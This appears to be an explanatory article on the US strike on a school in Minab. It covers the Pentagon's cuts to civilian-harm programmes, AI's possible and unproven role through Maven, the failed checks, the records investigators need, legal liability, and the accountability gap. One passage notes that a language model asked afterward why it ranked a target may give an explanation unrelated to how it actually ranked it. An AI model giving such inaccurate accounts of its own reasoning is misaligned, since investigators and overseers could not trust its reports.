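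The DoW Office of Inspector General reviewed the plan in its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (13 May 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the review found officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the program and might be violating federal law by doing so. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* interprets the finding more strongly, as a violation of both law and department policy.

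The Pentagon had also stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's findings became public, Cooper said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) noted in May that the database could have helped do so. A former chief of harm assessments at the center thought even the inspector general's report was a "whitewash".

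Hegseth made the cuts against senior officers' advice, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). They reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. The Pentagon still acknowledges some civilian deaths, but its count for 2025, covered in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), leaves out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

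Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster. He worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterward, work that the Pentagon has cut.

### What is known about AI's role

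Nobody has established that AI contributed to the strike on the school. US forces used Maven widely in the war, but that does not show that Maven or a language model proposed, ranked or reviewed the building as a target.

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In May, Lyngaas still described the question as open in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

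Other accounts suggest that AI played a part. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he calls AI's role unclear in the same passage. O'Connor lists overreliance on AI among the causes cited in media reports. Both writers describe findings that the public cannot read. The officials who blame human error may also want to protect a tool that the Pentagon is expanding.

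AI could have made the error worse without causing it. Just Security suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA label, it may have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the public debate focuses too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook a school for a base, because AI can also amplify existing failures. Lawfare goes further and treats bad data in a target-selection system as the likely cause.

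These are reasonable hypotheses, and an investigator could test them by finding out which programs used the building's file, what they displayed, and whether staff would have examined the file more closely without them. The databases reportedly displayed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was old, which counts against the idea that software hid the problem.

### Which check should have caught the error

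According to press reports that the senators cite, an analyst recorded as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but used a digital tool that was not connected to the database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database. Before the Belgrade bombing, nobody had entered the embassy's new address in the targeting databases either, but in Minab's case an analyst had recorded the correct information where planners would not see it.

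The last good chance to catch the error came in the weeks of planning before the war. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings about old intelligence, and two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the campaign. If that account is right, the warnings should have saved the school. Planners had time to check the target because the building could not move and the United States chose when to attack, and a single recent satellite image would have shown a playground.

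Legal review was unlikely to catch the mistake. A military lawyer reading a file on a naval building has no reason to object unless they ask how old the file is. Semafor makes a similar point about other reviewers, who would have had little reason to doubt the file unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

A human who initiated the strike would not necessarily have seen more than one who monitored it. Officials say people currently start and approve US strikes, but that did not help in Minab, because those people relied on an outdated file. The initiator would have had more time. Planners had weeks to order a new image, whereas someone watching software attack a thousand targets in a day might have had a minute or two for each. Someone monitoring the strike on live video might have noticed children in the yard,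 but the reporting mentions no live video, and a map icon would have shown only a naval building.

In this case, the system's default treatment of old files matters more than who starts the strike. Commanders could bypass the warnings, and the strikes went ahead. If the system had held back every target with an old file until somebody attached a recent image, the school would have stayed off the list whether a person or a program had nominated it.

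Investigators also have to determine whether anyone assessed the first impact before the second and third missiles arrived. If the crew launched all three with no plan to look again, neither an initiator nor a monitor had a chance to save the children in the prayer room.

### The records an investigator needs

To reconstruct who knew what, an investigator needs more than the target file as it looks today, because staff may have corrected it since. An AI-supported strike should leave at least the following:

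- a copy of the database entry as it stood at the time, with the date and source of each item
- the versions of the software and models that staff used, with their settings and instructions
- the software's proposals, its confidence scores and the options it ranked lower
- every warning on the screen, the name of the person who dismissed it and the reason
- the documents and images that each reviewer opened, and for how long
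- the name of the approving officer, the time of approval and the legal advice
- the weapon's own data, any video and any attempt to stop the attack

In the Minab case, the record of warnings would probably be the most valuable. It could show whether a commander dismissed a warning about this building or approved one blanket exception for hundreds of targets. The difference affects who was at fault and how serious the fault was.

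The Cove proposes a spoken procedure for Australian units. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud before authorizing the strike. Afterward the unit would keep a record of the model, its confidence, the evidence staff used to verify the target and any concern about the training data. Reading the items aloud takes a few seconds and would make it harder for a commander to claim later that nobody had mentioned a problem.

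Someone must also preserve the software. The Pentagon has since recruited other companies to replace Claude in Maven, so an investigator who wanted to repeat a query from February would need the old model and the data it had then. Asking a language model afterward why it ranked a target so high is a poor substitute, because its explanation may have little to do with how it produced the ranking.

### When a mistaken strike is a crime

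A strike on a school can violate the law of war without being a war crime. The school was not a military objective, but the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was one. On the US view, the strike's legality depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on a label that had been wrong for about ten years.

Just Security says such reliance is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, and that failing to verify is itself a violation. Gary Corn, the former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and the output of any AI system involved.

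War crimes also have a mental element, so prosecutors must prove what the accused intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". An officer who mistakes a school for a naval office, even carelessly, does not intend to attack a school. Recklessness, in which someone sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, is harder to classify. The UN tribunal that convicted Galić accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge.

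| What the approving officer believed or knew | Violation of the law of war, on the US view | War crime | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believed that the building was a naval office | Probably none | No | No |
| Believed it, but carelessly skipped a required check | Yes | No, where the crime requires intent | Possible |
| Saw a serious risk that the building was civilian and went ahead | Yes | Disputed | Likely, if the officer had a duty to resolve the doubt |
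| Knew that it was a working school with no military use | Yes | Yes | Yes, though prosecutors would bring graver charges |

The law excuses honest, reasonable mistakes for the same reason that it judges proportionality without hindsight. Punishing officers for every wrong result would also give them a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

Based on the reports so far, Minab looks like carelessness, and possibly recklessness. According to Just Security, nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Commanders reportedly knew that their intelligence was old, but that is different from knowing that a particular building might be a school, so prosecutors would need to see what the warnings contained.

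The more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. Prosecutors would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that the accused intended to hit a school. The federal war crimes statute is less promising because it excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack.

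Past cases suggest a court-martial is unlikely. In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military took administrative action against 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges.

### The state, the commander, the operator and the developer

The United States is responsible under international law for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the employee who knew about the school was not the one who approved the strike, because both acted on its behalf. If the strike was unlawful, the United States owes reparation. Iran would have trouble enforcing that obligation, since the US government no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has no automatic jurisdiction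 because neither country has joined it.

The United States has usually paid victims without admitting legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655. It also paid $4.5 million to people injured in the Belgrade embassy bombing and to the families of those killed. A payment for Minab seems unlikely while the president doubts that the missile was American.

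A *commander* is responsible for his or her own decisions, such as approving a target despite a warning. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a stricter test, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but its test for military commanders includes "should have known".

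The lower threshold would not help much in a case like Minab, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there may be no crime. Software cannot commit a crime, so a commander cannot incur command responsibility for an AI system's error. The commander would have to answer directly for the decision to rely on the system.

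*Operators* answer for what they knew or should have known in their own jobs. They must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but a missile crew that receives coordinates for a naval building cannot tell that the order is unlawful. A person monitoring the strike with live video and a working stop command bears more responsibility if there was time to use them.

*Developers* are the hardest to hold responsible. Just Security notes that Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it doesn't cover a company's engineers or civilian analysts at the DIA. US courts also shield many military contractors from lawsuits if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier that concealed a known error rate would have a much weaker defense. In most other cases, the practical sanction is losing the contract.

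### Whether AI creates an accountability gap

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that they create an accountability gap, in which people die wrongly and nobody can fairly be blamed. In a well-known 2007 version of the argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reasoned that the programmer cannot foresee everything the machine will do, the commander does not control its choice of target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The Pentagon answers, in a statement to Lyngaas, that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

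The Pentagon is right that an officer cannot avoid a charge just by blaming Maven. But its statement assigning responsibility to "the chain of command" does not show that anyone would be culpable. A court would still need proof of intent for most war crimes, or proof of a neglected duty for dereliction.

The Minab strike suggests that the gap in responsibility predates AI, because everything that happened there could have happened with paper files. The analyst who saw the school did not approve the strike, and the people who approved it apparently did not know about the school. After nine months, the public still does not know whether anyone will face discipline.

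AI could still widen the gap, partly because relying on software is more reasonable when the software is good. If the Pentagon had tested a system thoroughly and found it right 99 times in 100, an officer who relied on it the one time it was wrong would have a strong defense, and the developer could cite the same tests. Fewer people would die by mistake, which matters more than punishing someone, but fewer of those deaths would lead to a conviction.

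The Pentagon's position also risks putting the blame on whoever was closest to the weapon. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A monitor who had 25 seconds to spot an ambulance while watching four other attacks is easy to blame, but the officials who chose that workload made the more important decision.

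The Pentagon could close much of the gap in responsibility by assigning specific duties before a strike. It could require a named officer to confirm that the imagery is recent, another to certify the software's error rate in the conditions of the strike, and the commander who activates a monitored system to accept every target it may select. An officer who neglected one of these duties could then face a charge of dereliction and could not claim that the duty was someone else's.

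Some errors would remain even if everyone had done their duty. Convicting someone for those errors would be unjust, as it would be if a sound missile's fuze failed without warning, but the state could still compensate the victims. The argument that there is a responsibility gap is most persuasive when software chooses and attacks a target that no person has examined, because no one may have formed a belief about the target that a court could judge. In Minab, by contrast, commanders reportedly decided to go ahead despite the warnings, and the Pentagon has not identified them.
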